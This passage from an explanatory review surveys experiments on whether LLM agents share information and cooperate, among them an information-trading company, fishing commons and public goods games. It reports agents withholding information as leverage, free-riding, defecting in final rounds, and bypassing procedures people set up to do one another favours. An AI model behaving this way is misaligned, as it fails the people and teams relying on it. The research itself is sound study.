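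One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini agents proposed direct swaps, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tended to answer requests first to build goodwill. These differences matter more because all ten agents in each group ran on the same model. If every agent waits for another to send first, nobody sends anything, but one agent that waits might do little damage in a group where the other nine share freely. Yadav and colleagues didn't test mixed groups.

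Some of this bargaining may come from a misunderstanding. Another o3 agent planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", even though senders always kept their copy. The instructions use the word "transferring" for sending a piece, which could suggest that the sender loses it. They also include a board listing every agent's revenue and a warning that agents can alter the values they send. An agent could reasonably conclude from all this that the workplace is competitive, despite the instruction to cooperate.

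The entries are also weaker evidence than the term "private thoughts" implies. Each agent was instructed to write them as part of its answer and to explain its "complete strategy", so they are different from the hidden reasoning that a model like o3 produces before it answers. Each agent also saw its past entries in later rounds, so an early remark about leverage could encourage more. The search also counted every use of the word "leverage", including innocent ones such as leveraging a sales figure.

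A bigger difficulty is that the models' language doesn't always match their behaviour. Only 0.1 percent of o3-mini's entries mentioned withholding or leverage, even though the analysed runs averaged only 27 finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues say the entries confirm that the models that failed to cooperate did so deliberately. That is a fair reading for o3 and, to a lesser extent, for GPT-5-mini, but o3-mini's entries suggest overload or poor execution instead.

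### Instructions, a bonus and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes meant to be easy for a designer to make. One spelled out the three steps of the best policy. Another added the $1,000 bonus for each piece of information shared. The last hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agent's record of its own earlier thoughts. The figures are again percentages of the ceiling.

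| Model | No change | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sharing | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, and o3 is the only model for which it worked better than both of the other changes. This is the study's best evidence that motive matters, because the bonus gave agents no new ability to find or send anything. But it also drew attention to sharing, so an agent that had overlooked the importance of replying might have improved for that reason. Even with the bonus, o3 finished fewer than half the possible tasks. Indifference can't explain the remaining shortfall, because an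 agent that cared only about its own earnings, and not about outdoing others, would have sent every piece it could for $1,000 each.

Yadav and colleagues present explicit steps as the remedy for models that can't execute and the bonus for those that won't cooperate. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this division. By their own test it failed at giving information, yet the steps helped it more than the bonus did. One of the steps is to send what others request, so the steps address giving as well as asking. Telling an agent to "cooperate" may not make clear that replying comes first, and a designer can fix that by adding one sentence to the instructions.

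The effect of hiding scores is hard to interpret. Hiding them helped o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, perhaps because their agents stopped comparing themselves with others. But the agents also lost their old notes and a stream of system messages, and a shorter, less cluttered context could also have helped. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, but its results varied so much between the five runs that the drop may be due to chance.

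### Whether capable models cooperate less

The paper's title asks whether more capable models are less cooperative, and the comparison between o3 and the smaller o3-mini suggests that they could be. Across all eight models, however, capability and output were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16. The researchers measured capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of anonymous answers. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't establish either that more capable models cooperate less or that capability makes no difference.

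Output is also an imperfect measure of cooperation because it depends on agents' requests and submissions too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models tested and the best at replying to automatic requests, while GPT-4.1-mini was weak at almost everything. In the plain-language summary on the ICML conference's page, Yadav and colleagues write that "many refused" to help and that some of the most capable models were among the least helpful. But with automatic requests, three of the eight models fell below a fifth of the ceiling, and refusal isn't the most likely explanation for at least one of them.

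With 30 rounds instead of 20, the overall results were similar, though o3 rose from 17 to 25 percent of the ceiling and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 79 to 83 percent. The extra rounds evidently helped o3's agents get past some of their early standoffs.

### Facts that nobody brings up

In Yadav and colleagues' company, every agent could see which pieces the others needed. People in real workplaces often have to work that out for themselves. Suppose a group of four must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben, whose merits all count equally. Everyone knows three of Ana's merits and one of Ben's. Each member also knows one more of Ben's merits that nobody else knows. Every member therefore sees Ana ahead by three to two, but together they know of five merits for Ben.

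No member gains by keeping quiet, but three of the four have to volunteer their fact about Ben before everyone prefers him. If only one does, the other three see a tie and the speaker still prefers Ana. If the discussion opens with each member naming a favourite, all four will name Ana, and a single point in Ben's favour will then seem too minor to mention.

Anthropic tested groups of agents on hidden profiles, which are decisions where members must pool what each of them knows to find the right option. The agents discussed each decision and then voted, in 400 episodes for each model. Groups running on Mythos 5 did far better than the rest. The other models' groups chose the right option in 17 to 36 percent of episodes, about as well as chance or worse, since four voters tossing coins would give it a majority 31 percent of the time. A single fully informed agent almost always got the same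 decisions right.

Anthropic found that performance rose with a model's general intelligence. The o3 comparison suggests the opposite, but the two results are compatible. A more intelligent agent may be better at recognising that a private fact is decisive without being more willing to give away something it regards as a bargaining chip. Agents in a hidden profile have nothing to bargain over, so only their ability to recognise the decisive fact matters.

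Human groups make the same mistake. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups in such experiments spend much more time discussing facts that all members know than facts that only one member knows. These groups are also much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone has all the facts. Language models learn from a great deal of human discussion, but that alone doesn't show that they got the habit from it.

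Anthropic's percentages don't separate groups in which nobody mentioned the fact from groups in which somebody did and the rest ignored it. The difference matters to designers because telling agents to speak up addresses only the first problem. Telling them to give more weight to a single dissenter makes them more useful in a hidden profile, but also easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and several models trusted the liar for too long.

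### Withholding as a label

Researchers who study failed teams of agents often use the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025), a list of failure types that includes "information withholding". The label covers both a bargaining o3 agent and a hiring panel that never got around to discussing Ben's merits, so we can't tell from a count of such cases how often agents withhold information on purpose.

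*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the list to three models before and after training them to work together. After training, the agents disclosed more of their private information on hidden-profile tasks and ignored one another's input in 22.8 percent of cases, down from 26.3. Yet the rate of information withholding barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.7 percent. That rate combines three kinds of task, including mathematical discussions, so it may hide an improvement on hidden-profile tasks. Or the agents may have learned to say more without learning which fact their teammates were missing.

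### Noticing that someone needs help

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Wu, Pappu and colleagues tried to find out where in this process agents go wrong. They put 19 models, many of them current in late 2026, into small teams with a scripted teammate who causes a problem. They counted only tasks that a model could solve alone when given all the facts, so a low score reflects trouble with teamwork rather than with the task.

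In the tests of sharing and seeking information, a teammate holds the deciding fact without realising that it matters, and the model has to ask questions until the teammate reveals it. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94 percent of the tests, Claude Opus 5.5 92 percent and GPT-6 Astra 91 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 74 percent, and the models with downloadable weights averaged 30 percent. The tests measure how well a model asks for information, so a model could pass all of them and still be slow to answer when somebody asks it for something.

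When models failed these tests, they had seldom recognised the problem. The same was true when a teammate needed help that nobody had asked for. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at six models and found that in 88 of 91 failures, the model had never noticed the need. When a model did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. The researchers judged what a model had noticed from its messages, so they would have counted a model that saw a need and kept quiet as not having noticed. Even so, the results suggest that agents rarely considered openly whether to help and then decided against it.

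In one task, the model works in a university purchasing team. A supplier announces that prices will rise by 9 percent on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an order for £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, which saved £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and protected its own orders, but never opened the queue. In another task, a colleague had put a patient with a latex allergy fourth on a surgery list, although the unit's rules required him to go first. Opus moved the patient, but Astra never looked at the list.

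Neither model is simply the more helpful one, and an agent's workload also seems to matter. Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of task on quiet days and on busy ones, when the model had its own work and routine messages kept arriving. Three leading models stepped in 92 percent of the time on quiet days and 72 percent on busy ones. This is some evidence that the number of requests, and not just reluctance, held back o3-mini in the earlier experiment.

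### Messages that arrive and still don't help

An agent can also share everything it knows without its partner learning anything. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents try to solve a six-by-six maze. Each agent had a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked for up to 50 turns, but had to agree on every move. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0.75 for stopping two steps short on an eight-step route.

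To separate teamwork from skill at mazes, the researchers also tested each model alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps. About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the full map, and only about a third did significantly worse when they had to combine the halves. When two copies of the same model each had one half-map, nearly all models did worse than they had alone. Pairs of o3 averaged 0.88, pairs of GPT-4.1 0.55 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini 0.39. The drop was especially large for small models that developers had trained to imitate larger ones. In an earlier abstract, Davidson and colleagues wrote that some of these small models fail almost completely in certain pairings.

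The transcripts contain plenty of sharing. In one, two Grok 3 agents listed their squares differently, the first by row and then column, the second by column and then row. Neither noticed the mismatch, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The second agent then reported a wall where the first had seen a clear path. The first agent accepted the correction and apologised, although its own map had been right.

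Which model spoke first had a surprisingly large effect. When o3 began a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, it typically listed every square it could see, explained its coordinates and asked for the missing squares, and the pair averaged 0.77. When GPT-4.1-mini began, it might just suggest moving right, and o3 tended to copy this casual style; those pairs averaged 0.62. Results also improved substantially when o3 wrote only the first message and a second copy of GPT-4.1-mini then replaced it. Bringing o3 in later to help two weaker agents worked less well.

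o3 did very well in the maze but very badly in Yadav and colleagues' company. In the maze, neither agent can make progress without the other, so an agent that withholds a square only delays itself, whereas in the company an agent's own revenue never depended on what it sent. The tasks also differ in the number of agents and the amount of text to keep track of, among other things, but the contrast is consistent with the view that o3's failure to share information in the company was partly due to incentives.

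The content of an agent's message matters as much as its clarity. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only estimate a 50 percent chance that the order is right. Exchanging these estimates teaches them nothing, but telling each other which types they know settles the question. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) builds on a theory in which ideal reasoners pool their knowledge by exchanging beliefs until they agree. The connector example is a problem for a simple version of that approach, because the two agents agree from the start even though neither knows whether the order is right.

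Chu and Shen also checked which facts reached the final decision-maker, to distinguish facts that were never sent from those that were misused. In one task, one agent has an error code, another has the manual needed to look it up, and messages have a strict length limit. Two Qwen models got all 100 cases right when the agent with the code stated it first, compared with 74 when the manual's holder had to guess what to send. But the agent running on a small Gemma model left out the code in 32 of 50 cases, which would look like withholding to an observer even though the agent had no obvious motive to withhold it.

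An agent can also answer wrongly after receiving complete information. A Qwen model given a whole 1,024-entry manual in compressed form answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 once it had more room to reason. These results come from small models on artificial tasks, so the rates may not hold for stronger models. The method would still work with stronger models, and it would resolve the ambiguity in Anthropic's hidden-profile results.

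### Finding whoever has the resource

Every agent in Yadav and colleagues' company could use a directory to look up where to ask. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) has no directory. It spreads more than 100,000 software tools over a network of agents, each of which can talk only to its immediate neighbours. A task needs particular tools in a particular order, and only a tool's owner can run it. An agent that receives a request can run its own tool and return the result, forward the request or reject it.

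Agents running on a mid-sized Qwen model completed 5.2 percent of the tasks. Telling them to seek help, return useful results and forward requests raised this only to 7.8 percent. When the software instead forwarded every request to all neighbours, the agents completed 40.6 percent. They completed 53.7 percent, with much less traffic, under a system that let them practise on the network beforehand and gave them a memory of which neighbours had been useful.

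The large gain from forwarding everything suggests that the agents mostly didn't know whom to ask. If they had been holding back because nobody had asked them to cooperate, the instruction should have helped more. But automatic forwarding also overrides any agent that would have rejected or ignored a request, so the gain isn't proof. Yadav and colleagues' method of automating one half of the exchange at a time would be useful here too.

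Two further studies attribute agents' failures to a mixture of causes. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) finds that agents share too little information, reason poorly and are weak at mathematics. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, agents fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in very simple games because they reason poorly about what the partner will do.

### What is known about newer models

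All eight models in Yadav and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have rerun the experiment on models from late 2026. The closest evidence is mixed. The leading models in Wu and colleagues' tests are good at getting facts from teammates, and Mythos 5 does far better on hidden-profile tasks than the other models Anthropic tested. Both results concern noticing and asking, skills o3 already had.

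*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found agents willing to help one another, in contrast to o3's bargaining. It tested smaller 2026 models from several companies on programming work, where each agent received only its own results. The agents did favours for one another, mostly on request and sometimes unprompted, and seldom refused outright. The paper warns that such favours can bypass the procedures people have set up. Because these agents were doing work for each other rather than passing on facts, a current model might still bargain over information it could share without losing anything.

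## What agents do when sharing costs them something

The agents in Yadav and colleagues' company kept a copy of every fact they sent, but an agent that gives away computing budget, or leaves part of a common resource for others, ends up with less itself, so the payoffs favour withholding. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, mostly give less than models that answer straight away. Results from 2026 suggest that this was specific to certain models and set-ups, not a general effect of reasoning.

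### Fishing from a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or ten each, without depleting it. A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below five tons. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

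An agent that takes more than its share gains at first but loses later. Suppose four agents take ten tons each and the fifth takes 30. The 30 tons left in the lake grow to 60, and from then on the group can take only 30 tons a month, or six each, without shrinking the stock further. The fifth agent gains 20 tons in the first month and loses four in every later month. Over 11 more months it loses 44 tons, so even a selfish agent should hold back if it looks far enough ahead. With fewer than five months left, it ends up with more by taking the extra 20 tons.

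Most of the 15 models emptied the lake. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 53 percent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47 percent, GPT-4-turbo with 40, Qwen-110B with 20 and GPT-4 with 7. The weaker models never did, and many of them used up everything in the first month. In those runs, agents ended with 20 tons each, but they would have had 120 if they had taken less at a time.

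An agent that gives up 100 tons to get 20 is acting against its own interest, which Piatti and colleagues attribute to poor foresight. They tested separately how often each model chose a sustainable catch when it had no group to talk to, and these scores accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. In another test, they added a sentence to each agent's memory that told it the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The idea comes from the moral question "What if everybody does that?", but the sentence also gives agents a number they had trouble calculating, and that number may explain more of the gain than the moral reasoning does.

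Discussion also helped. Among the four best models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 percent. A community that had learned restraint was still vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. When an agent instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent. In at least one run, the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less.

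### Newer models on the lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives the fishing agents a reason to take fish, because an agent drops out permanently if it gets less than seven tons in a round and has no savings to cover the gap. Five agents need 35 tons, and the full lake can supply 50. Across eight newer models, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 72.5 percent of runs, and no agent dropped out in 52.5 percent.

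The differences between models were very large, though the estimates are rough because each model had only five runs. Groups running on GPT-5.4 Mini took exactly the 35 tons they needed and always survived. Groups running on Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and depleted the lake in under three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished, yet on average only 1.6 of the five were left at the end, so most of them starved while fish that could have fed everyone went uncaught. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports something similar for small models that started out altruistic in a rich environment.

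A single agent now rarely catches more than the sustainable limit for the whole group. In the original experiment, even GPT-4o's agents exceeded that limit in 11 percent of their catches, but in Rehm's runs the figure never rose above about 1 percent. When newer groups ruin the lake, they mostly do it through five moderately large catches.

The lake also gives some evidence against the idea that reasoning makes agents less cooperative. In one environment of the 2025 study on norms, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept a shared resource going significantly longer than every other model. Rehm tested extended reasoning in a lake that shrinks until it can't feed five agents, where the agents could propose rules and vote on them. Runs without starvation rose from one in 40 to 11 in 40, but all 11 groups avoided starvation by removing members, so only some of the original group survived. Qwen 3.5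 Flash did worse with extended reasoning, with its runs ending after three rounds on average instead of ten.

### Why a calculating agent contributes nothing

Looking ahead helps an agent on the lake because it will need the fish later. But in a single round of the public goods game, an agent that calculates its own payoff has reason to give nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a token for each one it puts in. The table shows what one agent ends up with.

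| What the other six give | The agent gives 20 | The agent gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| 10 each | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Nothing | 4.6 | 20.0 |

In every row, the agent is 15.4 tokens better off giving nothing. If all seven agents give nothing for this reason, each ends the round with 20 tokens instead of the 32 it could have had.

An agent that considers later rounds may find that it is better off giving. Suppose the others give everything until somebody free-rides, and then never give again. By free-riding, the agent gains 15.4 tokens once and loses 12 in every later round. If d is again the weight it puts on the next round, giving is the better choice when d is at least 15.4/27.4, or about 0.56. So a model that calculates its own payoff will give nothing if it considers one round at a time, or if it believes that the others won't react.

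### Groups with and without punishment

In an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents chose between two groups, each with its own pot, at the start of each of 15 rounds. In one group, members could see the contributions and then spend tokens from a second allowance of 20 to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the receiver one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the receiver. The other group had no rewards or punishments. All seven agents in a run used the same model, and they couldn't talk. The software shuffled their labels every round so that no agent could single out another for what it had done in earlier rounds.

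Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable. If each of the other six agents spends one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it gained. But the punishers get nothing back for their tokens in that round, so a selfish agent would leave the punishing to others, which creates a second social dilemma.

The first four models in the table are non-reasoning models and the rest are reasoning ones. If everyone gave 20 tokens, each agent would earn 52 a round including the second allowance, and if nobody gave anything, each would earn 40.

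| Model | Average gift (of 20) | Chose the punishing group | Gave 5 or less | Earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
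| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The researchers found four patterns of behavior. With each of the four non-reasoning models, groups reached high contributions and kept them up. o1-mini's agents contributed less and less, left the punishing group and ended at zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini's agents gave roughly the same amount, such as ten tokens, whatever happened around them. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between giving and withholding, but the researchers could afford only one run of each.

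Llama's agents gave about as much as people did in the experiment this one was based on (Gürerk et al., 2006). People in that experiment gave 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them ended up in the punishing group. They handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the agents of every model rewarded more than they punished, and GPT-4o's agents hardly punished at all. GPT-4o's agents had no free-riders to punish, however, so it is unclear whether they would punish one.

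The results for o3-mini don't fit the paper's title well. As its reasoning effort rose from low to high, its average gift rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its earnings fell. With gifts of that size, high-effort agents should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round before any punishment. They earned 37, less than if nobody had given anything. Punishment accounted for the difference, so their low earnings came at least partly from punishing one another, not only from withholding tokens.

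### What the agents thought they were doing

o1-mini's explanations read like a textbook. One of its agents wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". The prompt may have encouraged this, because it called the task "a public goods game", and a model will have met that phrase in its training text next to an explanation of why rational players free-ride. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked by rewriting the game as a community project with investments. Llama's behaviour hardly changed. The share of o1-mini's gifts that were five tokens or less fell from 69 to 46 percent. o1-mini was still much the less cooperative of the two, as the researchers say, but a third of its free-riding disappeared with a change of wording, at least in the single run they made.

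These prompts did not tell agents to maximise their score, so withholding can't be explained as following that instruction. But they did show each agent its running total and its rank in past rounds, and asked it to reason about "the best strategy". An agent that sees its rank may start trying to beat the others, which gives it a further reason to withhold.

Agents in the cooperative groups mentioned helping cooperation in 92 percent of their explanations for what they gave, compared with 28 percent for o1-mini's agents, but they also appealed to their own payoff in 85 percent. One Llama agent planned to give all 20 tokens in order to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Giving everything does not maximize an agent's own payoff within a round, because it loses about three quarters of a token for each token it gives. The agent also hoped to influence how others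 would reward it, which is a better reason to give. Still, some of Llama's generosity may have come from miscalculating its payoff.

### Giving before and after reasoning

Llama and o1-mini differ in much more than reasoning, so a better test is to vary how much a single model reasons. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game. Four players each had 100 points to keep or contribute, and the software doubled the contributions and split them equally among the players. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, the rate dropped by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it was 33 percent. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect.

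The prompt gave no goal and described the best strategy as uncertain. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o chose the steps itself, and the last was to ensure its self-interest, so the selfish aim came from the model. This is the best evidence that reasoning itself can reduce giving, although it comes from one model that OpenAI hadn't specially trained to reason.

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. The table also includes the dictator game, in which a player decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner with none.

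| Models compared | Contributed to the public good: without reasoning | With reasoning | Average gift in the dictator game: without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% | 50 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% | 47 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% | 49 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% | 41 | 32 |

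Reasoning models gave less in every comparison, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude was the only model the researchers tested with reasoning both on and off, and the switch made little difference to its contributions to the public good. The dictator game also shows that none of these models is purely selfish. A selfish player would give its partner nothing, since nobody can reward or punish it, but the reasoning models gave away 28 to 42 points on average.

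DeepSeek's models behaved very differently from game to game. V3 contributed in only 23 of 100 trials of this one-round public goods game, but gave 14 of its 20 tokens in the repeated game with punishment. R1 never contributed in the one-round game, but did best at preserving a shared resource in the study on norms. A player in a one-round game earns more by keeping its points, while a group sharing a lake does better by thinking ahead, so the same skill can lead to opposite behaviour.

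### Mixed groups and the spread of norms

Agents in use will often meet agents built on other models. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from every combination of GPT-4o and o1 and had each group play ten rounds, without telling the agents how long the game would last. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to exclude each group's starting points, which would make the maximum 4,000.

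In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents began by contributing 95 percent of the time and the o1 agents 20 percent. The GPT-4o agents' rate then fell by more than the o1 agents' rate rose, so cooperation in the group dropped from about 58 percent to below 50. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners throughout, at their partners' expense, but groups with more o1 agents earned less.

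This conflict matters for any process that keeps successful agents and drops the others, such as a company choosing which model to use next. In a group with two contributors and two free-riders, each contributor ends the round with 100 points and each free-rider with 200, so copying the top earner spreads free-riding. Copying the group with the highest average spreads contributing instead, because a group of four contributors averages 200 points per agent, compared with 150 in the mixed group.

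Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied selection of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives something up so that another gains more. According to a summary by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, repeated interactions and selection over generations led to a variety of social norms. Selection doesn't necessarily favour generous norms, because donors lose something with each gift. A norm of giving can last only if generous agents receive more in return than stingy ones, for instance because others remember who gave.

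### Reasoning models in 2026

Newer reasoning models cooperate readily with partners who cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, with the options presented as a green and a blue project. If both players cooperated, each got 5 points, and if both defected, each got 3. If only one defected, it got 7 and the other got 2. A generous script always cooperated after the model cooperated and often did so even after the model defected. An extortionate script cooperated just enough to give the model a reason to keep cooperating.

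Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds. Three older non-reasoning models cooperated in 43 to 57 percent, so the results show no sign of a general decline in cooperation. The main difference is that the newer models adjusted more to their partners' behavior. They cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners, compared with 74 percent for the older models, and only 18 percent of the time with extortionate partners.

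de Melo and colleagues also changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always best for the player itself, whatever the partner did. The newer models then cooperated every time. The older ones did so only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. A model that turns down free points in this game evidently isn't choosing by payoff, and when such a model cooperates in a real dilemma, that is weak evidence of generosity. Some of the goodwill that reasoning seemed to destroy in 2025 may have been confusion.

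The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers point out that the newer models differ from the older ones in training and size as well as in reasoning. The newer models also had to explain every choice, which the older ones didn't have to do in the main runs. In a two-player game, an agent can respond directly to its partner, but in a group of seven it can't withhold its contribution from a free-rider without hurting everyone else. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found it harder to get models to cooperate in the public goods game than in any of its other games. Success with a single generous partner therefore doesn't overturn the results for larger groups.

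In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size, generation or ability to reason. Reasoning made little difference in the two pairs of models that allow a fairly direct comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 or 40 percent of the time both with and without extended thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for its Thinking version.

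Trends over time also differ by company. Cooperation rates for OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The decline doesn't extend to all of OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time.

These rates depend on who the partners were. Affonso's strongest models played only against scripts, once in each combination, while GPT-5 Nano and the other cheaper models also played one another. A model that returns favours will look less cooperative when its partners defect. Partner behaviour can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, though, because the model cooperated only 2 percent of the time even when its partner had just cooperated, compared with 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

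### One model, several answers

The same model's cooperation rate can differ widely between studies, so a single rate is a poor guide to how it behaves in general. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, but in 8 percent of Affonso's cooperation games. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in the public goods game with punishment. In Affonso's games, however, it rewarded defection, cooperating 22 percent of the time after its partner had defected and 14 percent after its partner had cooperated.

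Wording is one likely reason. Li and Shirado described the cooperative option as giving points to a partner and always listed it first. Affonso labeled the options with arbitrary letters in random order, so the model had to work out from the payoffs which one was cooperative. A model that answers quickly may respond to the word "give" more than to the numbers. Affonso's games also lasted several rounds, while the others lasted one. *The Memory Curse* (2026) suggests that memory also matters, linking longer recall of past rounds to a decline in cooperative intent.

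Many models also don't respond as people do to conditions that strongly affect human cooperation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 percent of the time with a fixed partner, who could return favours, but only 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing, as the logic of reciprocity predicts. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, which would make its agents easy to exploit.

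*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recommends specifying the environment agents interact in instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of a model. Games can still be informative if they resemble the work the agents will do. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports a link between how models cooperate and how well teams of those models do on scientific tasks.

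### The last round

The newer models differ most when they know a relationship is about to end. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round, much like a self-interested player who reasons backwards from the last round and so never cooperates. Other models stop cooperating only in the last round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time at first, stayed above 54 percent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, when people usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time.

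de Melo and colleagues saw a similar split among models facing a generous partner. GPT-5.2 always defected in the final round, which earned it 7 points instead of 5, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated to the end if its partner had a good reputation, unlike Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's games, where players had no reputations. For a designer, an agent's record on earlier jobs may therefore say little about the last one. If it shares its budget every night while a project is running, it may still keep everything on the final night, and a partner that knows which model it runs on could plan for that by withholding first.

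## Agents of different users competing for one resource

In most of the games described so far, an agent that kept its tokens or points was serving only itself. When an agent acts for a user, the user may want it to keep a resource. But if each agent serves only its own user, all the users can end up worse off than necessary. In recent experiments, groups of such agents mostly did worse than a single agent that served everybody.

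### Why loyal service can fail the group

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways delegating to agents can go wrong. In a control problem, an agent doesn't do what its user wants. In a cooperation problem, every agent does what its user wants, but the agents work badly together. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a passenger, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers that value by 3 for each passenger if both cars take the motorway, and by 2 if both take the beachfront road.

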